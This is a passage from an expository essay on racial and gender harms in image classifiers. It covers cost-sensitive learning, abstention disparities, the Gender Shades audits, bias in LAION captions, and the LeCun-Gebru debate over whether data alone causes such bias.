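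Russell offers no evidence from inside Google, so "almost certain" has to rest on how developers usually build classifiers. The inference is still reasonable, because Google's promise after the incident to be careful about certain words in photos of people suggests that it had taken little such care before. But *Human Compatible* places the equal costs in the learning algorithm, while by Russell's own division of roles they belong in the choice of label. Even if the costs were equal, that alone would not show that they caused the error. Sensible costs would have kept the label off the photos if the model had assigned a probability of 0.20 to Alciné's friend being a person, but at a probability of 0.00001, a cost of 1,000 would not have prevented it.

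Russell doesn't think Google could have written down the right costs, because a classifier with 2,000 labels has nearly 4 million possible confusions, each with its own cost. He proposes that the classifier treat the costs as uncertain, starting with a range of possible cost matrices and a probability for each. It would label a photo when doing so is safe under the likely matrices, return "don't know" for others, and ask people questions, such as whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal.

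If a machine is uncertain about the cost of an error and can learn nothing more, it should act as if the cost were fixed at its average. Suppose the machine assigns a 99 percent chance that calling a person a gorilla costs 1, and a 1 percent chance that it costs 100,000. The average is about 1,001, almost the same as the cost in the worked example. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, accepts this general point but says that it no longer holds once the machine can get more evidence about what people want.

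The benefit then comes from asking how bad a mistake would be. If a photo has a 1 percent chance of showing a person, a machine that can't ask should abstain, at a cost of 0.1. A machine that can ask will most likely learn that the mistake is minor and show the label, at an expected cost of 0.01. Otherwise it will learn that the mistake is terrible and abstain. With asking, the average cost is about 0.011, which is 0.089 less per photo, and one answer applies to every later photo. A fixed cost matrix can also make a classifier abstain, as Chow's rule does, so Russell's main addition is a way to find out the costs.

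The method depends on the machine's initial beliefs about how bad each error is. If it assigned zero probability to the possibility that confusing a person with an ape is catastrophic, it would not ask about that error. In his slides, Russell calls for a "structured" range of cost matrices, in which an answer about people and animals in general would presumably also apply to people and gorillas. Developers would then not have to list every insulting pair, though they would still have to think of the categories. Answers about costs also cannot correct a wrong probability. A machine that had learned how harmful the insult is would still show the label if it wrongly put the chance that the image showed a person at 0.00001.

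## Does training a classifier on unequal costs work?

In the gorilla example, the costs were applied at the last step, after ordinary training had produced the probabilities. Developers can also apply them earlier. Methods that make a classifier take unequal costs into account are called *cost-sensitive learning*, and most of them work in one of three ways.

*Weighting the loss* multiplies the loss on some training photos, so that a poor prediction for a photo of a person might count 99 times as much as one for a photo of a dog. *Resampling* shows the model some training photos more often or leaves others out. *Adjusting the decision* applies the expected-cost rule to the finished model's probabilities, without changing the training.

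Autor and colleagues tested the assumption that a model should train on the goal it will be judged by, and it failed on both kinds of images they used. Weighting is popular because this assumption seems obvious.

### X-rays, cats and maple trees

The first task was to diagnose 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or "no finding". The second was to classify small photos from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with 10 and 100 labels. In each experiment, one label received 99 times the weight of any other. For the photos, this was the hardest label to classify, "cat" in CIFAR-10 and "maple tree" in CIFAR-100.

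Autor and colleagues trained one model on the weighted loss and another on ordinary cross-entropy, then adjusted the second model's probabilities with a formula that applies the same weights. They trained each model five times and scored both on new images using the weighted loss.

| Label with extra weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after ordinary training and adjustment | Reduction in loss | Gain in final labels |
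|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Ordinary training followed by an adjustment had a lower loss than weighted training in every case. Except for infiltration, even its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The 27 percent difference for cats is small in absolute terms because the loss was already tiny.

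The last column shows scores for the labels themselves, with a correct label in the heavily weighted class counting 99 times as much as any other. Most of these gains are small or zero, since a better probability changes the label only if it crosses a threshold. Pneumonia is the exception, but it made up only 0.3 percent of the training images, so its score depends heavily on a few X-rays.

For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues found that ordinary training without the adjustment did worse than weighted training. The experiments therefore support applying costs after training, but not ignoring them.

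### Why weights can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing choosing a label from learning how to classify. Cost weights shift the choice of label in the right direction, but they can reduce how much the model gains from learning more.

Suppose that, going by everything the model has learned, an X-ray has a probability q of showing pneumonia. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on everything else, the weighted loss is lowest when the model reports

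99q / (99q + 1 − q)

If the loss on positive cases is weighted 100 times as heavily as the loss on negative ones, the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.92 when the true probability is 0.1, 0.99 when it is 0.5, and 0.999 when it is 0.9. Because all three outputs are high, training does less to teach the model to distinguish the cases. For example, if half of a set of X-rays have a 10 percent chance of showing pneumonia and the other half have a 90 percent chance, learning to tell the halves apart cuts the ordinary loss by 53 percent but the weighted loss by only 31 percent.

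At extreme probabilities the effect reverses, which matters for insulting labels. Correcting the earlier model's severe underestimate of the chance of a person lowered the ordinary loss by only about 0.059, but with a weight of 99 on photos of people, it would lower the loss by about 5.5. In theory, weights could therefore help with confident mistakes that no reasonable cost can prevent at the decision step.

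The evidence for this is not encouraging. Pneumonia was the rarest of the four diseases, so the network had to estimate very low probabilities, and weighting still did worse. But the experiments didn't test whether weighting can remove one particular confident mistake, and it may be better at that than at lowering the average.

### Costs that depend on two labels

The weights in these experiments depend only on the true label. A missed case of pneumonia has a weight of 99 whether the network called it a collapsed lung or found nothing. Penalizing "gorilla" more than other wrong labels for a person would require weights that also depend on the predicted label, because a weight on photos of people would penalize "statue" just as severely.

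One common way to turn pairwise costs into weights is to add up the costs for each true label. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels, an ordinary mistake costs 1, and calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000. The costs then add up to 1,998 for "person" and 999 for any other label. Examples of people therefore get only twice the weight of other examples, even though one mistake is a thousand times as bad as the others, and the extra weight applies equally to every mistake about people.

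Autor and colleagues propose a loss that keeps the pairs separate, but they don't test it. The loss gives each label credit according to how acceptable that label would be, given the true one. Judging from their formula, it would work badly here. With the same costs, "person" would earn a credit of 1,000 on a photo of a person, "toaster" 999 and "gorilla" 0. The ideal output for a photo that certainly shows a person would be about 0.001002 for "person" and 0.001001 for "toaster". The model would learn to avoid "gorilla" and almost nothing else about people.

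Resampling can represent pairwise costs by repeating a photo in proportion to its various costs, but this makes training slower and noisier. The expected-cost rule already handles pairwise costs, and for this kind of harm that is a better reason to use it than the percentages in the table.

### Weights that fade

Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photos were classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

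A small model has to get some training photos wrong, and the weights influence which ones. A large network can get all of them right, so it has no errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights also faded when they deliberately mislabelled 5 percent of the training photos, because the network memorised the wrong labels. Leaving photos of one animal out of the training data had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss did not undo it.

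Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading mathematically. Byrd and Lipton had already restored some of the effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large internal numbers in the network. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirms this for cats and dogs in equal numbers, but reports that the penalty did nothing when one class was rarer, which is the usual reason for weighting. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that larger models respond less to weights than smaller ones, and that a different loss function can overcome the problem.

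The most recent explanation is that weights help a network learn rare classes sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same result with or without weights, so weights help rare classes only if training stops before then.

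Fading doesn't explain the X-ray results, because those models reached their best scores within ten passes, when weights still matter. It may not affect every commercial classifier either. Byrd and Lipton also tested a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes, and the effect of extreme weights lasted more than 100 passes. But when a network fits all its training photos, the weights stop mattering and the photos determine how it classifies a new face, much as the data account predicts.

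### Fewer mistakes, but no milder

Other researchers try to make mistakes less serious instead of less frequent. They usually measure severity with a *label hierarchy*, a tree in which "husky" and "malamute" share a small branch and "toaster" is far away. The severity of a mistake is the height at which the branches of the true and predicted labels meet.

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, compared well-known ImageNet classifiers from several years. The number of mistakes had fallen sharply, but their average severity had hardly changed. They then added the label hierarchy to the loss function. On a dataset with 608 labels, one version lowered the average severity from 6.97 to 6.58 but raised the error rate from 31.6 to 37.2 percent.

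Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) found in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that the new losses reduced the average severity of mistakes largely by adding mild ones, while leaving the severe ones in place. If a classifier makes ten mistakes of severity 8 and then adds ten of severity 2, its average severity falls from 8 to 5, although every serious mistake is still there.

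Putting the hierarchy into training also made the model's probabilities less reliable. With ordinary cross-entropy, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 1.6 percentage points on the same collection. With one of the hierarchical losses at its strongest setting, the gap was 57 points, which a standard correction reduced to 11. A developer who trained this way to reduce serious mistakes would have worse probabilities to use in the expected-cost rule.

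Karthik and colleagues recommend ordinary training followed by the expected-cost rule, with distances in the tree as the costs. This improved the ranking of the alternatives but barely changed which label came first. They explained this by proving that costs taken from a tree can never overturn a label with a probability above 0.5. Suppose "gorilla" has probability p, and its branch meets that of "person" at height h. Choosing "person" has an expected cost of at least h × p, and choosing "gorilla" at most h × (1 − p), plus the same amount in both cases for labels outside the shared branch. If p is above 0.5, "gorilla" always has the lower expected cost.

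Newer classifiers do somewhat better, though not because of costs. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures with captions instead of single labels. CLIP made fewer severe mistakes on ImageNet than networks trained on ImageNet's own labels, perhaps because captions contain information about which things are alike. Adding tree costs at the decision step lowered CLIP's average severity only from 5.46 to 5.39.

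Training with a hierarchy has clearly worked in at least one case. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two classifiers of diatoms, a kind of microscopic algae, one trained only on species and the other also trained on the higher biological groups. Each made 67 mistakes on 219 images, but 92.5 percent of the second classifier's mistakes stayed within the right genus, compared with 67.2 percent of the first's. Because the totals are equal, the second classifier's higher percentage can't be the result of extra mild mistakes.

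Costs based on a biological tree can understate representational harm. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) still scores severity by counting how many biological ranks separate the answer from the truth. Humans and gorillas belong to the same family, so on this scale, calling a person a gorilla is a milder mistake than calling them a dog. A developer could draw a different tree that places people far from apes. But when Bertinetto and colleagues trained on randomly rearranged trees, mistakes measured by those trees were much worse, which suggests that training can't easily separate things that look alike.

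### Which groups lose their labels?

Abstention avoids some of these problems, since the classifier doesn't have to find a better label. But it relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true for one group even if it is true for most people.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) raised the confidence a model needed before it gave an answer. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, which covered photos, X-rays and text. On CelebA, where the model identified hair colour in celebrity photos, accuracy for the worst-off combination of hair colour and gender fell as the model abstained more. On a dataset of sentence pairs, having the model answer only the half it was most confident about raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, while the next-worst group's rose from 77 to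 95 percent.

The cause was confident mistakes by models that had learned shortcuts, such as using gender as a clue to hair colour, which failed for people who didn't fit the pattern. Abstaining removed the uncertain answers first, many of them correct, and left the confident wrong ones. A stricter threshold could likewise fail to remove a gorilla label from a badly lit photo of a Black person if the model was confident in it.

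The opposite problem also occurs. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so the classifier withholds labels more often for them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about small subgroups, which an audit of a few broad groups can miss. In a photo app, a family with darker skin might no longer get insulting labels but find that searches for "graduation" or "birthday" return fewer of their pictures, partly erasing them from the results.

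Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained the models to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. The method requires a group label for each training example, so to use it for skin tone or race, somebody would have to label the training photos. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* also cites a 2024 method that balances abstentions across groups. This would spread the inconvenience more fairly, though it wouldn't by itself remove the confident mistakes.

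### A million costs

Training a classifier on unequal costs requires someone to specify the cost of each confusion, which Russell doubted anyone could do for a large label set. Even with 1,000 labels, there are 999,000 possible ways to mistake one label for another. At ten seconds each, one person working full time would need about 70 weeks to assign all the costs.

People's answers would also depend on how they were asked. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated wrong descriptions of pictures, and they ranked mistakes about gender, age, colour and type in a different order from the participants in a 2020 study. The earlier study recruited people online and showed them a correct description for comparison, and either difference might have changed the ranking.

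A coarse scale would be quicker. *Beyond Seeing* (2026), which is about models that describe images, scores mistakes as minor, moderate or major, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. These numbers are far too close together to use as costs. If wrongly showing "gorilla" cost 3 and wrongly showing "person" cost 1, the threshold for "gorilla" would be 0.75, and the blurred photos with a probability of 0.80 would still get the label. The method also averages the scores within a description, so one major mistake and three minor ones come to 1.5, less than a single moderate mistake. Three levels could work if the top one were worth thousands of points and the scores weren't averaged.

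Developers can also save work by grouping labels. Sorting 1,000 labels into 20 categories, such as people, apes, vehicles and food, leaves 380 costs to set between categories and 20 within them. Unlike distances in a tree, these costs can differ by direction, for example 1,000 for labeling a person as an ape and 1 for labeling an ape as a person.

A list of forbidden confusions is shorter still. With 10 labels for people and 20 for animals that people use as insults, the list has 200 entries, and every other mistake keeps a cost of 1. The list covers most of what a developer at Google would have wanted in 2015 and takes an afternoon to write. But a list with "gorilla" and not "animal" would not have covered the iPhone's error of filing photos of Black people under "Animal". A hierarchy is useful here because a developer can forbid the whole animal branch at once.

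Insults that don't follow the branches are harder to catch. A developer could instead rate how bad each label would be on a photo of a person it doesn't fit. This takes 1,000 judgments rather than a million, and it would catch labels like "criminal" that a list of animals would miss. It would still miss labels that are harmless for most people but insulting for some.

### What costs can prevent

With a suitable cost, the expected-cost rule prevents a listed insult whenever the model gives the harmless label enough probability. Suppose a classifier that treats all errors alike labels 100 photos of people "gorilla", and gives "person" a probability of at least 0.0001 in 90 of them. At the costs in the worked example, the rule would remove the "gorilla" label from those 90 photos without any new training images, but it would also remove it from some photos of real gorillas.

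The other ten photos would keep the label. To correct them without blocking the label, the developer has to change what the model learns about the people in them. Jones and colleagues found that confident mistakes were most common in the groups the models already served worst. A cost rule on its own is least likely to protect those groups, so the results suggest making this change first.

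## How much of the harm comes from the training data?

Developers usually try to correct a classifier's confident mistakes by training it on different photos, and the data account gives them a good reason to. A neural network starts training with random internal numbers, so it doesn't associate dark skin with apes or crime until it learns to from the examples. The loss function contains no term for race. If one network, with one loss and one decision rule, fails far more often on some people than on others, the difference has to come from the photos, either those it was trained on or those it classifies in use.

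People use "bad data" for two faults that need different repairs. A dataset may have too few examples of a group, so the classifier predicts poorly for its members. Or it may have plenty of examples that carry a hostile association, such as pictures of Black men with captions that mention crime unusually often.

More photos of the same kind help only when examples are missing. Suppose 2 percent of the captions on photos of one group mention crime, compared with 1 percent for everyone else. An estimate of that 2 percent has a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points with 100 photos and 0.14 points with 10,000. The extra photos bring the estimate closer to 2 percent, but they don't remove the difference between the groups.

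### Too few dark-skinned faces

The best case for fixing these harms through data comes from software that labels faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Light-skinned people made up about 80 percent of one common test collection and 86 percent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

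In spring 2017, the services classified 88 to 94 percent of the portraits correctly. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the portraits but at least 61 percent of each service's errors. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that two of the services did hardly better than chance on women with the darkest skin type, with error rates of about 47 percent.

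All three companies then released new versions, and Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018.

| Service | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Same group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

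Overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not achieve the improvement by making results worse for everyone else. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

The results also bear on Zunger's suggestion that photography was part of Google's problem. In the South African portraits, which had the most consistent lighting and poses, Microsoft's 2017 service misclassified only darker-skinned women, calling 23.8 percent of them men. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that picture quality could not fully explain the gap. They added that skin colour might not fully explain it either, because darker skin may correlate with face shapes or styles of hair and dress that were rare in the training photos. The 2018 versions did much better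 on the same portraits.

Microsoft and IBM both reported changing their models as well as their training data, which makes it hard to credit the data alone for the improvement. In June 2018, Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test collections, begun gathering new photos with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT Media Lab that IBM's new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different, more robust neural network. Buolamwini and Raji found the least information from Face++, though they looked only at English-language sources. None of the companies published the make-up of its training photos before or after the changes. Separating the causes would require training the old network on the new photos and the new network on the old ones.

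The companies' thresholds mattered too. Face++ got 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women wrong in 2017 but only 0.7 percent of darker-skinned men. A different threshold would probably have labeled many more of the women correctly and some more of the men incorrectly, without any new photos. IBM reported an error of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, far below the 17 percent in the table, because it counted only answers with a confidence above 99 percent. Leaving out the other answers is a form of abstention, which is worse the more women it leaves without an answer.

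So the audits are strong evidence that companies could fix the gap within months, but weaker evidence that data alone fixed it. They also concern a classifier with two labels. Neither label is an insult in itself, although calling a Black woman a man can demean her. Gains on this task also don't guarantee gains on others. In a later test of 189 face-recognition algorithms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

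### What it costs to collect more faces

Filling gaps in training data requires people to supply the missing photos. The contractors who collected face scans for Google in 2019 reportedly targeted homeless people and students. According to Prospect, they allegedly went to major American cities and offered dark-skinned homeless people $5 Starbucks gift cards. The New York Times reports that Google executives called the episode "very disturbing" at the time.

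The scans were meant to improve a product for people it had served badly. But a homeless person who needs five dollars cannot easily refuse, and is unlikely to own the phone. By seeking a particular kind of face, Google put the burden of the repair on some of the poorest members of the group the repair was supposed to help.

After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from photos people had posted on Flickr under open licences, without asking whether they wanted to be in a face-recognition dataset. It also announced a smaller set of 36,000 images in equal numbers across ethnicities, genders and ages, which Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018) describes as a tool for finding and correcting bias.

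A balanced collection also requires somebody to decide which group each person belongs to. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* warns that, besides the usual privacy risks, the collector may miscategorise people or use their information in ways they never expected. Both risks are greatest for marginalised groups. Katzman and colleagues would add that sorting faces by race can itself reify race, so a developer who repairs one representational harm this way risks causing another.

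### Captions about crime

Hanna Wallach, one of the researchers who distinguished representational from allocative harms, worked with Microsoft's team on its gender classifier. In the company's statement, she says that a system trained on decisions from a biased society will reproduce that society's biases. A more complete dataset would not solve this problem. Her colleague Ece Kamar called the gender classifier "mainly a technical challenge" by comparison.

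Until recently, researchers could only guess how large this problem was in the datasets used to train modern image models. One of those datasets, LAION-400M, contains about 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text, and developers have trained many public versions of CLIP on it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to draw 276 million boxes around the people in these images. They discarded the smallest boxes and had a classifier label the perceived gender and race of the people in the remaining 200 million. On a sample of 648 images, two human annotators often disagreed about race, and the classifier agreed with them nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The classifier marked more than half the boxes "unclear".

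Girrbach and colleagues then selected every picture whose caption contained one of 63 words related to crime. Black people's share of these pictures was 51 percent larger than their share of the whole collection. For people perceived as Middle Eastern, it was 206 percent larger, or about three times as large. The shares of white and East Asian people were each 22 percent smaller.

White people outnumber Black people about four to one in LAION-400M, but the dataset still has roughly 14 million bounding boxes around Black people. A model trained on it therefore has many examples of Black faces, and the problem is what the captions associate with them. A caption describes a whole picture, so a person in a picture captioned with the word "murder" may be a victim, a detective or an actor. A model that learns by matching pictures to captions can still pick up the association.

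To find out how much of this reaches a trained model, Girrbach and colleagues turned to gender, for which they had more data. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they measured the proportion of women in the pictures whose captions contained the word, and how much more closely CLIP associated the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men. A linear fit between the two measures accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related LAION data, the figure was about 64 percent. They summarize these results as 60 to 70 percent of gender bias.

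The figure of 60 to 70 percent measures how well the data predict which words lean towards women or men, and by how much compared with other words. It doesn't measure the share of the harm that the data cause. If a model doubled every imbalance in its training data, the straight line would fit perfectly and the figure would be 100 percent, although half of each resulting imbalance would have come from the model.

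Doubling is plausible. Suppose 60 percent of the people in a collection's cooking pictures are women, and a classifier must label cooks who are too blurred to make out. A well-calibrated model gives each one a 0.60 probability of being a woman. The rule that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad then labels every blurred cook a woman, turning 60 percent into 100. The error leans toward women because of the data, but most of its size comes from the decision rule.

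The remaining 30 to 40 percent is not a measure of the algorithm's contribution either. Some of it probably comes from indirect links in the data, as when "sailor" often appears near another word that is associated with men, and some must be measurement noise. Girrbach and colleagues did not test cause directly by retraining a model on altered captions. Still, CLIP must have learned to associate sailors with men from something, and with a correlation this strong across thousands of words, its training captions are the obvious source. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. So the link between crime and Black people is well documented in the data, but nobody has measured how much of it these models learn.

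### Five times as much data

If hostile captions cause the harm, training on more of them shouldn't reduce it. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion pictures from the same source. They tested the models on 597 studio portraits in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. For each portrait, the models chose among eight descriptions: a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal and a suspicious person.

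With more data, the models became less likely to choose the ape labels. The effect on the "criminal" label depended on model size. Its probability rose by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men in the larger models, but fell by 20 percent and 47 percent in the smaller ones. An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane and others, 2023), had reported only a rise, with the average "criminal" score for Black men increasing from 0.22 to 0.65.

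These results are fragile. Only three designs had versions trained on each collection, and only one of those was large, so the contrast between large and small models rests on a single large design. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, or another wording of the same labels, could easily reverse the results. The collections also differed in more than size. LAION-2B's makers accepted pictures whose captions matched them less closely, and Mozilla Foundation reports that hateful and other harmful content was nearly 12 percent more common in it. Still, the experiment shows that adding data from the same source can make a harmful label more common, which is a risk for developers who hope to solve the problem with scale.

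It also suggests that "gorilla" and "criminal" are different kinds of mistake. People and gorillas look different, and a network with enough examples can learn to tell them apart. A portrait doesn't show whether somebody has committed a crime, so the model can rely only on associations, which a larger model may learn more thoroughly. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues found something similar for first impressions of faces in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024). CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler social biases, and the pattern of those biases looked more like the human one.

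More training data seems more useful when the problem is a misleading shortcut. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models on tasks where shortcuts fail, such as recognising blond men, or a pickup truck in a city street. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. On the vehicle task, which was the harder one, this score was almost unrelated to the number of parameters (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect) but moderately correlated with the amount of training data (0.41). Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

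How the data was selected also mattered. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7 percent on the worst group of vehicles, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1 percent. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, which is too strong because the two averages cover different sets of models. Their seven sets of closely matched models do support an effect of filtering. But two of Google's models, from families trained on the same 10 billion pictures, scored 86.4 and 73.6 percent, so the collection alone doesn't determine the score.

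Filtering can also remove one harm and leave another. The models in *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting web pictures, had at most a 0.1 percent probability of classifying faces from any group as non-human, but they mistook 20.7 percent of Black men for women. The developers had blurred faces in the training pictures to protect privacy, which may have contributed.

### LeCun, Gebru and the blurry face

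The best-known argument about this question began in June 2020 with PULSE, a tool that turned a blurry photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. PULSE searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator, can produce for one that matches the blurry photo when shrunk. Yann LeCun blamed the generator's training photos, which were mostly of white people. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and was helping to lead Google's Ethical AI team at the time, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets. She pointed him to her recent tutorial, where, according to VentureBeat, she said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math".

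LeCun replied that he had never said data were the only cause. In tweets collected by The Gradient, he listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and how people deploy the system. But he maintained that data were the main cause in modern systems. Engineers used to design by hand the features a program looked for, and could build their own prejudices into them, whereas a modern network starts from raw pixels. Choosing one standard architecture over another, he argued, won't bias a system against any particular kind of people.

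Other researchers disputed the technical claim. Maxim Raginsky replied that what a system learns depends on the interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss, and that bias should be no exception. Yoav Goldberg noted that systems often amplify a small bias in their data. Charles Isbell worried that engineers who blame the data stop examining the assumptions in their own designs. LeCun closed a 17-tweet explanation by asking for a less emotional discussion, which many readers found condescending towards Gebru, a Black woman and an expert on the subject. Gebru ended the conversation, and LeCun soon announced that he was leaving Twitter.

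LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why one program produced white faces. Gebru was talking about harm, which also depends on who uses a system and on whom, and even an accurate classifier can do harm. Some evidence supports each side on LeCun's narrower question. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, the developers of PULSE trained it on a more diverse dataset, and it then got people's race right 79 to 90 percent of the time. But according to a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann kept the same StyleGAN model, changed only the random points where the search started, and got more varied faces from the blurry image of Obama, including more that weren't white.

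Klingemann's test covers one picture, so it gives no error rate. It shows that the generator could produce such faces and that PULSE's search had missed them. The mistake required both a generator biased toward white faces and a search that followed that bias. Because changing either one would help, it makes no sense to assign a percentage of the harm to the data.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi made a similar point about the loss function. He wrote that if such a system is trained on the entire American population, a loss that favours the average will make almost everyone look white, while a loss that favours the median might make more people look Black. The choice of loss does matter, but which loss is better depends on the data. Suppose that 60 percent of the faces that fit a blurry picture have a skin brightness of 0.3 and 40 percent have 0.8. The average is 0.5, which is lighter than most of those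 faces, and the median is 0.3, so his argument works. If the proportions are reversed, the average is 0.6 and the median is 0.8, so the loss he preferred would make the face lighter.

Even LeCun's remedy is hard to classify as purely a data fix. He thought the most efficient repair was to show the network every category equally often during training. This is resampling, a standard method of cost-sensitive learning. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, promptly pointed out that it is "also an algorithmic choice".

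Sara Hooker argues against a purely data-based explanation in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Developers can rarely foresee everything they would need to fix in the data, so she argues that they should also look at their own design choices, some of which affect how accurate a model is for under-represented groups. One is the length of training. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, as in the experiment with handwritten digits, so if a developer stops early to save money, the model will not have fully learned the patterns of rare groups. Another is differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one person's record. The model can still learn what members of a group have in common from thousands of records, but if there are only ten, the protection may prevent it from learning about the group at all.

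LeCun's point about architectures still partly holds. A short training run hurts whichever group is rare in the data, not Black people in particular. But a developer who can't find more photos of that group can still reduce the harm by training for longer, and one who has found them can lose part of the benefit by stopping too soon.

Hooker's examples all concern groups with too few records, and her remedies are less promising for hostile associations. A model that trains for longer on captions linking Black men with crime has more time to learn the link. To weaken that link, developers have to change the captions, choose different pictures or stop the system from using the label.

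## Can a label do harm when it is applied correctly?

Some labels do harm even when the classifier makes no mistake. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a tagger that labels a photo of women marching for the vote as "people", "walking" and "street". All three labels are correct, but leaving out the injustice the women were marching against is a way of erasing them.

Correct labels can also stereotype. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on photos of members of the US Congress, using labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for the same photos. CLIP applied "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The hair labels may all have been right, but someone who reads thousands of such labels gets the impression that women matter for their looks and men for their jobs.

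Higher accuracy doesn't prevent this harm. Engelmann and Susser discuss image searches in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce at the time, but arguably still reinforced women's lower status. Engelmann and Susser accept that there are reasonable arguments for showing the workforce as it is.

More photos wouldn't help in these cases, and a penalty for wrong labels would never apply. The developer has to change which labels the classifier may use, or when it may use them.

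### ImageNet's 2,832 kinds of people

Most researchers know ImageNet through the 1,000 categories of its annual contest, only three of which are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full collection has 14 million images in 21,841 categories, and 2,832 of those are for people. ImageNet's builders took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words from Princeton that groups nouns by meaning and arranges them in a tree. WordNet includes insults, which belong in a dictionary but not in a list of things to look for in photos.

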